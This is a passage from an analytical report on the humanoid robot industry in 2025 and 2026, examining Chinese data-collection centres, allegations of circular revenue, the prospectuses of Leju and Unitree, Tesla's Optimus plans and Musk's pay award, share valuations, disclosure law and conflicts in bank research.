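*估值泡沫还是真实需求？* (李, 田 and 李, 2026) reports that China had 106 data-collection centres by August 2026, and that the 84 in operation had yet to find a stable business model. 钛媒体's *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户*, a contributor's column, gives a similar count for the end of June, with more than 70 in use and 46 under construction or planned. It reports 83 robots at a centre in Hefei and 150 at one in Changzhou. If the 84 operating centres averaged 100 robots each, they would hold 8,400, nearly half the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. The real number is probably lower, because the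 best-known centres tend to be large and some centres now record people wearing cameras instead of using robots.

Jin Ge, who runs the robot maker Lingyu, told 李 and colleagues that nearly all centres use the buy-back arrangement. Centres have taken almost half of the roughly 300 robots Lingyu has shipped.

Leju, another Shenzhen maker, has applied to list in mainland China and so had to disclose how much it depends on these customers. Its main humanoid series, Kuafu, earned 79.9 million yuan from data collection in 2025, or 44.94% of the series' revenue, according to 钛媒体's account of the prospectus. That was 31% of Leju's total revenue, which rose from 56 million yuan in 2024 to 258 million in 2025. Without its data-collection sales, Leju's revenue would still have more than tripled.

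One customer, a development company in Beijing's Shijingshan district, accounted for 33 million yuan of Leju's 2025 revenue. The two have also signed contracts worth 83 million yuan, which Leju is still fulfilling. The district body that controls this customer reportedly also controls a fund that owns shares in Leju.

RealMan, a different maker, operated Beijing's first training centre for humanoids, also in Shijingshan. The centre opened in March 2025 with plans for 108 robots, and the district expected it to create a 5 billion yuan market for robot data services within three years. Even if all 108 robots had recorded day and night for those three years and buyers had paid 1,000 yuan for every hour, the data would have been worth only 2.8 billion yuan.

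The centre stopped operating in August 2026, after less than 18 months. RealMan said the site had produced tens of millions of movement fragments but was still a laboratory setting. The company said it was moving its robots to real workplaces, where operators would steer them remotely. Zhongguancun Tongli, the company leading the project, blamed the quality and precision of RealMan's data. It told reporters it could not verify RealMan's claim to have sold some of the data, and that the income was too low to cover the running costs. The centre has since reopened without RealMan, using a different recording technology.

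RealMan took its own robots when it left, so the closure is not evidence that anyone inflated robot sales there. The closure is still relevant to the last step of the loop, because a centre that cannot sell its data at a profit has little reason to order more robots.

### The allegations of 2026

In WeChat posts on 9 September 2026, Shao Tianlan, the founder of the industrial robotics company Mech-Mind, accused some famous, highly valued robot companies of creating false and unsustainable revenue through data-collection centres and through deals with local governments, investors and suppliers. He called the practice illegal and unethical and supported stricter listing requirements, according to 虎嗅's *人形机器人IPO风声趋紧* (2026).

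Shao also questioned the basis for a claim that local authorities supported the listing of the maker Galbot. Galbot said on 12 September that malicious rumours about the company and its managers were false and that it had gone to the police, according to 第一财经's *银河通用：网传关于银河通用及管理团队的相关内容均属不实信息* (2026). Shao replied that the police report had nothing to do with him, according to the headline of IFH智博会's *视频|银河通用报案 邵兰天回应：与我无关* (2026).

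Shao sells to the same industry and may well know of such deals, but the coverage of his posts cites no contracts or accounts, and he declined to comment further to The Straits Times. His company, Mech-Mind, had listed in Hong Kong eight days before the first post, so he was calling for stricter listing standards just after it had met the existing ones. Mech-Mind also competes for investors' money with the companies he criticised, though his posts could have hurt it too by putting investors off robotics in general.

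In October, the data supplier whom Huang interviewed for the business magazine Caijing, identified by the pseudonym Lao Tai, gave a more detailed account. He said he had signed contracts worth several million yuan with a robot company, in which one side bought hardware and the other bought data. Neither side delivered anything, but the money went from one to the other and back, and both recorded revenue. In more elaborate versions, he said, the money passes through three or four companies before returning to the first.

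Lao Tai also described investments that require the company receiving the money to make purchases. For every yuan invested, the company must buy 0.5 or 0.7 yuan's worth, or two or three yuan's worth in the harshest deals. The investor's money then becomes another company's sales.

These paper contracts are much worse than the data-centre loop, in which the centre at least receives and uses the robots. Lao Tai's account deserves some weight because he admitted taking part, which was against his interest. But he is a single anonymous source, some of his stories came from colleagues, and Caijing named none of the companies. He also has a grievance against robot makers, who keep cutting what they pay him for data.

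A case outside robotics illustrates what proof of inflated revenue could look like. In September 2026 Zhejiang's securities regulator notified Shuyuan Technology, a state-controlled company in Hangzhou, of proposed fines for inflating revenue by more than 900 million yuan, according to 华夏时报's *地方国企财务造假 监管拟重罚1690万 老牌国企虚增营收超9亿* (2026). The regulator named a customer, gave dates and amounts, and found that contracts and payments formed a closed loop in which no real goods moved. In 2020 one set of these sales added 167 million yuan to revenue but only 9.4 million to profit. Circular sales often produce this gap because the company has to pay back nearly everything it receives.

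Nobody has published such evidence about a named humanoid maker. 钛媒体 pointed out in mid-October that no regulator or auditor had confirmed Lao Tai's or Shao's claims, and that still appears to be true in early December. The closest thing to independent support concerns a leading robot maker that has not been named. 字母榜's *人形机器人都被上市逼成了“武bot* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that an auditor made the company remove some related-party revenue from the listing documents it filed in late 2025, though an auditor can require this without suspecting fraud.

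宋's headline claim that 80% of orders may be false depends on counting an order as commercial only if the customer bought the robots for production, accepted delivery, and can run them steadily without engineers standing by. IDC assigned 85% of 2025 shipments to shows, education and similar uses. Those shipments fail 宋's test, as do the pilot projects among the remaining 15%, so 宋 concludes that at least 80% of supposedly commercial orders are false.

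This calculation applies a share of shipments to orders, a different and much larger count. It also treats a university that has paid for and received a robot as a false commercial customer. The 80% may be a fair estimate of the share of robots that were not doing production work, but it doesn't measure the share of contracts that are fake. 宋 reports that investment firms have begun checking whether customers exist and have paid. The results of these checks would be much better evidence, but the firms rarely publish them.

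### When a sale to a partner is real

Defenders of the centres point to a shortage of data. According to a Guizhou government office that 黄 cites, China had about 500,000 hours of usable recordings from real settings in July 2026 and needed tens of millions. Small makers cannot afford to build their own training sites. 钛媒体 compares the centres to early public spending on solar power and electric cars, which paid for infrastructure before those industries could support themselves.

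The data shortage is real, but it is a better reason to buy data than to buy robots. Companies can now record people doing chores with head-mounted cameras, and Lao Tai sells the simplest of these recordings for 15 to 20 yuan an hour. Data from a robot costs at least 25 times as much, though it may still be worth the price for some purposes because it includes forces and joint angles that a camera misses. As head-camera recordings improve, a centre will find it harder to justify buying another hundred robots.

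Selling to partners is also normal in a young industry. A company that makes motors for a humanoid, or owns shares in its maker, has more reason than an unrelated company to put an unproven machine in its factory, and its engineers can help fix what breaks. Such related-party sales are generally legal if the seller discloses them. But the buyer may be partly supporting its own investment, so the sale is weaker evidence that unrelated companies will want the robot. An engineer with seven years in the industry told 字母榜 that most of the robots go to shareholders and distribution channels, including rental firms. That is one person's impression, and no published breakdown covers the whole industry.

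People in the industry disagree about when a sale to a data-collection centre is real. Jiang Zheyuan, founder of the robot maker Noetix, says it is real if the centre simply wants robots, but not if the centre also requires the maker to buy back the data. Jin Ge of Lingyu compares the buy-back to contract farming, in which a company agrees in advance to buy a farmer's crop. On this view, the deal is sound if the maker pays less than the market price for data it will use, and bogus if it pays a high price for data nobody needs. Each test suits its proposer's business. Noetix says it has had no orders from data-collection centres this year, while Lingyu depends on them.

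Accounting rules are closer to Jin's test. A company that buys something from its own customer at more than fair value generally has to subtract the excess from its revenue. But a maker could overpay considerably before an auditor could prove it. The auditor needs a market price to apply the rule, and data prices range from a few yuan an hour for recordings of doubtful origin to 1,000 yuan for robot data. Makers also record data in incompatible formats, so a centre's output may have only one possible buyer.

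### What a prospectus reveals

Because Unitree had to answer an exchange's questions, its listing documents reveal more about who buys its humanoids than its January press release about 2025 shipments did. Research and education customers supplied 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial and consumer customers 17.39%, and industrial customers 9.01%. If those shares held for the full year, industrial customers spent about 78 million yuan on Unitree's humanoids, and research and education customers spent about 640 million.

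Unitree also states in its prospectus that most humanoids on the market are still being tested for possible uses, and that it had not yet put its own general-purpose AI model into its products at scale. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are weaker evidence than the customer figures. The same caution can make forecasts too low. Unitree projected revenue of 1.05 to 1.13 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, and later reported 1.15 billion.

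Other numbers in the document suggest that Unitree's customers are real and spread out. About 44% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China, beyond the reach of Chinese local governments. Customers owed it 62 million yuan at the end of the year, less than two weeks' sales, and its operations brought in 670 million yuan of cash over the year. UBTech's operations used 784 million yuan of cash in the same year, according to 量子位ROBO's *36家敲钟的机器人公司* (2026). That outflow makes UBTech more dependent on investors' continued confidence, but it is not a sign of false sales, since a growing company may spend heavily on research and inventory.

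Regulators seem to have begun examining humanoid companies more closely in September 2026. The China Securities Regulatory Commission gave banks informal guidance that slowed humanoid listings, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. One source called it an effective freeze, while another said there was no formal ban. Mainland companies must also file with the commission before they list in Hong Kong, so its caution affects listings there too. Bankers told 财联社 (*机器人IPO门槛收紧？*, 2026) that reviewers now look for recurring revenue that a company has not inflated with subsidies, related-party deals or data-collection centres.

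The commission has published no new rule, and some bankers deny that anything has changed. *人形机器人IPO审核收紧？* (黄, 2026) cites one banker who said that reviewers had always applied this standard and were now paying particular attention to humanoid makers.

A source close to investors told The Straits Times that some companies' valuations could fall by 60% to 70% without the revenue linked to data-collection centres. This is one anonymous estimate. Leju got 31% of its revenue from data collection, so losing that revenue would reduce its valuation by 31% if the valuation were strictly proportional to sales. For a larger fall, investors would also have to lower their growth forecasts, which they might well do if the centres had supplied most of the growth.

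Investors have changed their checks as well. Tang Jincao, who chairs the investment firm Shuimu Capital, told Li and colleagues that investors now look at how long robots are switched on, how much electricity they use and how often they need repairs. These records are harder to fake than a signed acceptance form. Investors also trace who paid, whether a trading or leasing company stood in between, and whether the customer has ties to the maker's shareholders. Tang worries most when sales to customers close to the investors are growing very fast, the robots are mostly idle, and the maker itself buys most of the data.

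Hong Kong lets specialist technology companies file for a listing confidentially, so the public may not see a customer breakdown until shortly before the shares go on sale, and may never see one if the company postpones its listing. AgiBot confirmed in July 2026 that it was preparing to list in Hong Kong. By October it had dropped its plan to list that year, according to an industry source quoted in *IPO遇冷？* (田, 2026), and was reportedly raising at least 1 billion yuan privately at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan. AgiBot has not confirmed either report. If they are right, one of the world's two largest humanoid makers will enter 2027 without having published the kind of customer breakdown that Unitree had to provide.

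## Listed companies whose value rests on robots

Once a humanoid maker is listed on a stock exchange, its share price shows managers every trading day what investors think of its prospects, which gives them a reason to keep expectations high even when they aren't raising money. Tesla's chief executive expects its Optimus humanoid to supply most of the company's value, but Tesla mainly sells cars and has yet to earn revenue from Optimus. Unitree earns a profit from robots, but a tiny one compared with its market value.

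### How a product with no sales can support a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so investors may pay a lot for a product that earns nothing yet. Roughly, such a product adds this much to a company's value today:

added value = chance of success × value if it succeeds ÷ (1 + required yearly return)^(years until success)

Suppose a carmaker's existing business is worth $75 billion. Investors think its robots have a 20% chance of being worth $2 trillion in ten years, and they want a return of 10% a year. The robots add about $154 billion to the company's value today, roughly twice what the cars are worth, before the company has sold a robot. Small changes in these assumptions would change the company's value by billions of dollars.

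| What investors come to believe | Change in the company's value |
|---|---|
| The chance of success is 25%, up from 20% | +17% |
| Success will come a year later | −6% |
| The robots would be worth $1 trillion, down from $2 trillion | −34% |

A good speech or video might produce the first change at almost no cost. The other two rows suggest that a manager will defend the market's size harder than the schedule, since admitting a year's delay costs this company 6% of its value and admitting that the market is half as large costs it a third. A delay reduces the value further if investors take it as a sign that the robots may never work.

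### What a high share price pays for

The most direct benefit of a high share price is that a company can raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller stake. Unitree sold a 10% stake in August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share and raised about 6.10 billion yuan, according to China Daily. At the late October price of 666 yuan, it could have raised the same sum by selling about 2.5%. Unitree got no cash from the rise because it had already sold the shares, but if the price stays high, it can give up a smaller stake in its next share sale.

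Companies also pay staff in shares. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved 60 million more shares for a plan open to about 131,000 employees and directors, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). At their September price, the shares were worth $20 billion, or around $150,000 per eligible person. If the price halved, Tesla would have to give people twice as many shares, or make up the difference in cash, to pay them the same amount.

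Shares also help to keep staff, because employees who leave usually forfeit any they have not yet earned. Unitree staff subscribed for 270 million yuan of shares in the listing, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Caixin. At 666 yuan a share, those would be worth nearly 1.2 billion yuan. An engineer with a large paper gain has a good reason to stay and a reason not to contradict the founder's forecasts in public.

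### Fashionable labels and crowded markets

The carmaker example assumes that investors weigh chances and dates, but during a boom some respond to as little as a new company name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, studied 95 companies that switched to an internet-style name in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% on average over the ten days around the announcement, after adjusting for the market. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as those with a lot, and the gains showed no sign of reversing soon afterwards. After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that shares also rose when companies dropped the internet name.

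A new name brings in no customers, so these results are unusually clear evidence that a label alone can raise a share price. But they come from mostly small companies in a single mania, and Tesla and Unitree do make robots. The finding applies better to small listed firms that start presenting themselves as robotics businesses during a boom, and perhaps to parts makers whose shares move on rumours about Tesla.

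In *The Big Market Delusion* (2020), Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran describe an error that can affect serious companies as well. They argue that when a very large market seems about to open, each company and its backers expect to win a good part of it and underestimate how many rivals expect the same. Each share price may look defensible by itself, but together the prices imply more sales than the market can support. The paper's examples include online advertising companies in 2015.

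Suppose the humanoid market will eventually support companies worth $1 trillion in total, with no discount for the wait. If ten makers each trade at $250 billion because their shareholders expect a quarter of the market, the group is priced at 2.5 times what it can be worth. This can happen without anyone lying, and one or two of the ten may still turn out to be underpriced. But if shareholders give each company a one in ten chance of winning the whole market, each is worth $100 billion and the total is $1 trillion. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know the market share that investors expect on average, which we can't read from a share price.

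Investors make this error only if they underrate competitors, and Musk has given them some encouragement to do so. In October 2026 he claimed that nobody was close to Tesla in humanoids. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, judged that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along as Tesla.

### Tesla's pay award

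On 1 September 2025 Musk said that Tesla would derive about 80% of its value from Optimus, which was still in development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Will Derive 80% of Its Value From Optimus Robot, Musk Says* (2025). Two days later the board granted him the largest pay award in corporate history, with robots among its goals. The board must have been working on the award well before his remark, so the timing is weak evidence about his motives.

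The award consists of about 424 million shares, roughly 12% of Tesla, which Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, valued at $141.5 billion at the time. That implies that all of Tesla was worth about $1.2 trillion. Tesla (2025) reported net income of $5.9 billion in slides for shareholders, so investors were paying about 200 times its profit. At 20 times profit, Tesla would have been worth $118 billion. Most of its market value rested on robotaxis and robots, which earned little or nothing.

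Musk earns the shares in twelve equal parts. For the first, Tesla must reach a market value of $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational goals. For the second, it must reach $2.5 trillion and meet any two, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all twelve. Eight of the goals are profit targets. The other four are 20 million cars delivered over Tesla's history, 10 million subscriptions to its driving software, 1 million robotaxis in service and 1 million "Bots" delivered.

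Musk would therefore earn nothing for a million robots unless Tesla's market value also reached $2 trillion. If both happened, he would earn 1% of the company, worth $20 billion. He profits only from the rise in the share price since the grant, so Tesla would deduct $11.8 billion, leaving him about $8 billion.

The definitions in the agreement make the robot goal easier to meet than most reports suggest. A Bot is "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence" that Tesla makes, apart from vehicles. It need not be a humanoid, so a small wheeled home robot would count. A Bot counts as delivered when control of it first passes to a third party, or by a similar measure consistent with Tesla's accounts, which makes the goal a shipment target in the sequence of counts set out at the start. The agreement sets no minimum price and does not require the robot to do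 any work.

Under the terms as written, a robot that Tesla sold to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would also count, because SpaceX was not a Tesla subsidiary. Independent directors make the final decision on what counts, and they must interpret the terms in good faith.

The one million robots are also a total over ten years. The German broadcaster DW reported the target as a million a year, which would be far harder. If Tesla starts delivering to outside customers at the end of 2027, it will have more than seven and a half years left and will need to average about 130,000 deliveries a year.

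Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, defended the award in a newspaper article that Tesla filed with the regulator. "He gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals," she said. That is right about the market-value goals, but the agreement waives the operational goals in two cases. If Tesla comes under new control, only market value counts. After September 2028, Musk can also earn shares on market value alone if events outside Tesla's control, such as new regulations or a war, have badly hurt its chances of reaching a robot, robotaxi or software goal. In that case, Tesla's average market value over a year must be high enough.

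A merger between Tesla and SpaceX could trigger the first exception, depending on how the companies structured it. They were discussing a merger in December 2026, but Denholm said that they had not reached an agreement, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Other terms discourage Musk from pushing up the share price briefly. The market value must meet the target on both a six-month and a thirty-day average. Shares that he earns in the first five years vest only in March 2033, later ones in September 2035, and he must generally keep them for five years after earning them. A single good quarter therefore gains him almost nothing, and he gains most if investors keep believing for years that Optimus will be an enormous business.

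About 77% of the votes cast for or against the award were in favour. Tesla had told shareholders in a letter that it "could not risk losing the best leader in the industry". Investors who hold Tesla shares because of Musk's plans for robots had reason to agree, since the share price might fall if he left, even if the robots worked just as well.

### Musk lowers near-term expectations

In its third-quarter results, published on 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing Optimus at its plant in Fremont, California, and that the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. But 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the company gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or revenue and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

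Tesla has designed its Fremont line to build a million robots a year and has installed most of it. It is also preparing a line in Texas with a long-term design capacity of 10 million a year, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). On the earnings call, Musk said Fremont would need at least another year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Optimus has around 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits output.

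He said that the AI, the hands and the robot's durability all needed work, and that Tesla had to make sure a robot would not wear out after a month. He expected to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and to start delivering robots to other companies then, beginning with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. He also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

Before that, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Twenty thousand would exceed IDC's count of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. While Tesla kept the robots for practice, they would add nothing to shipments or useful robot-hours, like the robots on Figure's campus.

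Musk volunteered all this in a quarter when net profit fell 43%, which suggests he does not simply say whatever would raise the share price. Tesla's shares dropped more than 3% after hours, though the poor results alone may explain that. In January 2025 he had told investors to expect several thousand Optimus robots that year. Investors had seen that date pass, and they could soon have checked another near-term promise in the same way.

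Musk's long-range claims did not shrink. In September 2026 he promised that a billion humanoids would outproduce all of humanity within a decade, according to *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026). Tesla would need about 90 years to build a billion robots with both its lines at full design capacity, so other makers would have to supply nearly all of them by then.

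At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he forecast that Optimus could eventually bring in around 80% of Tesla's revenue and its Cybercab robotaxi about 15%. This is a bolder claim than the one about value in 2025, because a product can add to a company's value before it has any sales. Tesla's current revenue is about $112 billion a year. If the existing business kept that revenue and made up the remaining 5%, Optimus would have to bring in $1.8 trillion a year. Tesla has not announced a price, but at an illustrative $25,000 each, it would have to sell 72 million robots a year, more than six times the combined design capacity of the two lines. If the existing business shrank by half, it would still have to sell 36 million.

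From the carmaker example, we would expect later dates and totals that don't shrink, since a delay lowers a share price much less than a smaller market does. This pattern also fits an award that pays out over a decade. But an engineer who sincerely believed in the robot and had just learned how hard hands are to build would talk the same way, so the pattern can't show whether Musk is exaggerating.

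Spending is harder to interpret but more costly to fake. Tesla's research spending rose 69% in the third quarter and its capital spending more than doubled, which suggests that it takes its plans seriously. But it also cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from over $25 billion to about $20 billion, without saying which projects would get less money.

Some of October's caution had already faded by December, when Musk told shareholders that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, about the date he had previously given for the first industrial customers. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, pointed out that news reports worded this remark differently and that Musk still gave no number of robots.

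### Unitree's first months on the stock market

Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. Investors had offered to buy thousands of times as many shares as the company set aside for institutions, and the price rose from 150.80 yuan to a peak of 1,100 on the first day. By 15 October it had fallen to 404.03. On 29 October it was 666, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). The company's value fell from about 445 billion yuan at the peak to 163 billion at the low eight weeks later, while its published sales changed far less.

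The small number of shares available to trade probably made the swings larger. Unitree had sold only a tenth of the company, so trading in that tenth, or less, determined the value of the whole company. The keenest buyers could set the price by themselves, as in a private funding round.

Remarks by the founder, Wang Xingxing, may also have moved the share price. On 20 August, a Caixin headline reported that Unitree had opened about 15% lower and that Wang had said robots could not yet be deployed at scale for factory work. That fall cut the company's value by at least 24 billion yuan, about 14 times its 2025 revenue. On 23 October, another Caixin headline reported that Unitree's shares had risen by the maximum the exchange allows in a day, along with Wang's view that general-purpose AI models might solve physical AI. Two headlines are weak evidence, especially since the shares had risen sevenfold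 the day before the August fall and may well have dropped whatever he said. Even so, a founder who saw both price moves would conclude that cautious remarks can lower the company's value.

In the company's first results after listing, third-quarter revenue rose 70% to 665 million yuan, but net profit fell 17% to 113 million yuan because research spending had more than tripled. Revenue grew 56% over the first nine months of the year, far slower than in 2025, when it more than quadrupled.

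Whether Unitree's nine-month profit rose or fell also depends on which accurate figure is used. Net profit rose 271%, but mainly because a large one-off charge for share-based pay had reduced it a year earlier, according to Securities Times' *股价反弹超70%，宇树科技，上市后首份业绩出炉* (2026). Excluding one-off items, profit fell 19%.

In late October, Unitree published a warning about its share price after the shares outperformed the market by more than 30% in three trading days. The shares were trading at 465 times the company's profit over the past year, compared with an average of 38.5 times for makers of general industrial equipment. Unitree said its valuation could fall if commercial use of humanoids grew more slowly than expected.

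If Unitree's share price stayed constant, its profit would have to rise about twelvefold to bring its price-to-earnings ratio down from 465 to the average of 38.5. Shareholders would earn nothing during that time. For them to earn 10% a year, profit would have to grow for longer, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth in profit | Years to reach the average at a constant price | Years if the price rises 10% a year |
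|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| 56%, the growth in revenue so far in 2026 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Unitree's quarterly figures imply a profit of about 580 million yuan in the year to June 2026, so a twelvefold rise would bring annual profit to about 7 billion. At the third quarter's profit margin of 17%, that would require about 41 billion yuan in revenue. If humanoids still supplied half of that revenue at 160,000 yuan each, as in 2025, Unitree would have to sell about 130,000 of them a year. That is more than 20 times its 2025 deliveries and more than twice Counterpoint's forecast for the whole world in 2026. Prices will probably fall, which would raise the number required, but higher margins or more income from robot dogs would lower it.

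Unitree is growing fast and spending heavily on research, so the average for established equipment makers is a harsh comparison. But even if we add all its research spending so far in 2026 back to profit, the shares cost more than 300 times profit at 666 yuan. That price makes sense only if Unitree finds customers well beyond the universities and laboratories that provide most of its humanoid revenue.

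Wang told a conference of Unitree's partners, at about the time of the warning, that the company was preparing its production for a market of tens of millions or even hundreds of millions of robots. Its definite plans are much smaller. Unitree earmarked about 4.2 billion yuan from the listing for four projects. One is a factory, and nearly half the money is for research on AI models.

### What a wrong claim costs in each channel

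Wang's speech and the company's warning can both be true, since the market may become vast and the shares may still be overpriced. Their tones differ so much partly because they carry different legal penalties.

In the United States, the main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to social media posts as well as formal filings. In August 2018, Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him within two months. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and he stepped down as Tesla's chair. In 2023, a jury cleared him in a separate suit by investors. Both cases concerned a statement about the present, which people could check against what lenders had agreed.

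Forecasts have much more legal protection than claims about what a company has already done. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot win a suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Companies read out such a label at the start of an earnings call. Musk could therefore say fairly safely that deliveries would begin around the end of 2027, but he would not have this protection if he falsely claimed that Tesla had already delivered 5,000 robots. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

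The protection does not stop the SEC from suing, and it does not cover a company's financial statements. An auditor checks those once a year, and the chief executive must certify them and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report. Saying nothing is usually safer than making a forecast or stating a fact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, meaning one that does not make another statement misleading. Tesla could therefore leave its Optimus capacity blank at little legal risk, while a wrong number might have led to a lawsuit.

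False statements in a prospectus carry the heaviest penalties, because a company uses it to raise money from the public. American investors who bought shares relying on a false prospectus do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company hid important facts or invented major ones in its prospectus, China's Securities Law allows the regulator to fine it between 10% and 100% of the money it raised. For Unitree, the fine would be between 610 million and 6.1 billion yuan. The maximum fine for a false statement in an ordinary periodic report is 10 million yuan.

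The Shanghai exchange requires a notice like Unitree's when a company's share price moves abnormally, and the company has to check whether it has left anything important undisclosed. It can get into trouble for omitting a risk, and it gains little from sounding hopeful in a document meant to calm buyers.

| Channel | Main legal risk | What tends to appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post or conference speech | A fraud case if the speaker knowingly misstates a fact | Market sizes and distant totals |
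| Earnings call | The same, with strong protection for labelled forecasts | Dates, design capacities and reasons for delay |
| Audited annual report | Personal liability for the executives who certify it | Revenue, cash and standard warnings |
| Prospectus | Liability without proof of intent in the US, and fines of up to all the money raised in China | Customer types, past sales and long lists of risks |
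| Exchange notice | A penalty for omitting or misstating a risk | Warnings about the share price |

Unitree's notice, like the risk warnings in its prospectus, is weak evidence that its managers privately think the shares are overpriced. The notice's figures deserve more trust than its tone, since anyone can recompute the figure of 465 from the share price and the accounts. Likewise, a figure for Optimus capacity in Tesla's next quarterly report would be more informative than another forecast made on stage, and a count of robots delivered would be more informative still.

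## Bank research and the fees behind it

Investors who distrust a founder's forecast can turn to analysts at banks and brokers, who study companies and industries, forecast their earnings and advise clients which shares to buy. Their work is called sell-side research because the firms that publish it also sell shares and services to its readers. These analysts make some of the most hopeful forecasts in the humanoid industry. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid industry to repeat the growth of electric vehicles, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Banks may hope to earn fees from the companies that sell these robots.

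### How banks pay for research

Banks give clients most of their research without charging for each report, and recover the cost from other business, such as underwriting. A company that lists on a stock exchange hires banks as underwriters to prepare its documents, help set the share price and find buyers. AgiBot planned to sell 15% to 25% of its shares, according to The Standard's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year sources say*. At its target valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, it would have raised HK$6 billion to HK$12.5 billion. At an illustrative fee of 2%, its banks would have shared HK$120 million to HK$250 million ($15 million to $32 million). AgiBot is one of 30 to 50 Chinese startups heading for a listing, according to Caixin's *AgiBot Begins Hong Kong IPO Process as China’s Embodied-AI Startups Race* (2026). A company choosing among banks has little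 reason to hire one whose analyst expects its market to stay small.

Brokers also earn commissions when clients trade through them. An optimistic report on a robot maker can lead any client with money to invest to buy shares. A pessimistic one mainly prompts sales by clients who already own them, because betting against a share means borrowing it first, which many funds cannot do. Changing a forecast, up or down, gives clients another reason to trade. Goldman Sachs has a "basket" of Asian humanoid shares, which clients can trade as one product. *德银大幅上调人形机器人出货预测* (张, 2026) reports that the bank has described robotics shares in the region as a chance to get in early.

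Brokers also arrange meetings between large investors and company executives, and the investors pay for them with trading business. Executives choose whom they see, so an analyst who tells clients to sell may lose the meetings and the factory tours. This access matters a great deal with humanoids because most makers are private and publish little. *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！* (卜, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley based its June 2026 forecast partly on checks with parts suppliers. Those suppliers gain if investors expect more robots.

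Brown, Call, Clement and colleagues (2015), in *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, asked analysts what determined their pay, and about 44% said that success at generating underwriting business or trading commissions was very important. Analysts also have an incentive to be accurate, because large investors rate them and move their trading elsewhere if the advice is poor.

### The 2003 settlement

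In November 1999 Jack Grubman, perhaps the most influential telecoms analyst of the boom, raised his rating on AT&T from "hold" to "strong buy", apparently to help his employer, Salomon Smith Barney, win AT&T's banking business. After the dot-com crash, American regulators charged that analysts at the big firms had routinely published optimistic research to win such business. *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) reports that ten of the largest firms agreed in April 2003 to pay $1.4 billion, including $430 million for independent research for investors. Two more firms joined the settlement the following year.

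The settlement barred analysts from joining bankers at sales presentations and gave research departments their own supervisors. Firms had to base an analyst's pay on the quality of the research, not on the banking business it attracted. Each report had to disclose whether the firm did banking business with the company the report covered. Someone from the legal or compliance department often had to chaperone conversations between analysts and bankers.

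Two later studies compared recommendations before and after these reforms. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose banks had underwritten a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend it, but were still reluctant to publish a negative opinion. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that bias fell substantially at banks that had signed the settlement but persisted at those that had not, although new industry rules covered both groups. The settlement's penalties and special terms seem to have worked better than the general rules.

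Those special terms have now ended. On 5 December 2025 the SEC consented to lift them, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The twelve original banks included Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which all now publish research on humanoids. The banks must still follow Rule 2241, written by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the rule relies on barriers and policies that each firm designs and doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation.

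Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in The Wall Street Journal that the change might corrupt analysts again. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms and still forbids bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay. He added that the settlement had not stopped analysts at several banks bound by it from improperly soliciting work on a proposed listing. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, and Corwin and colleagues found persistent bias at banks outside the settlement, which gives reason to doubt his argument. But they mostly studied years before FINRA strengthened the rule in 2015, so their finding may not apply to the current rule.

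### What the studies found

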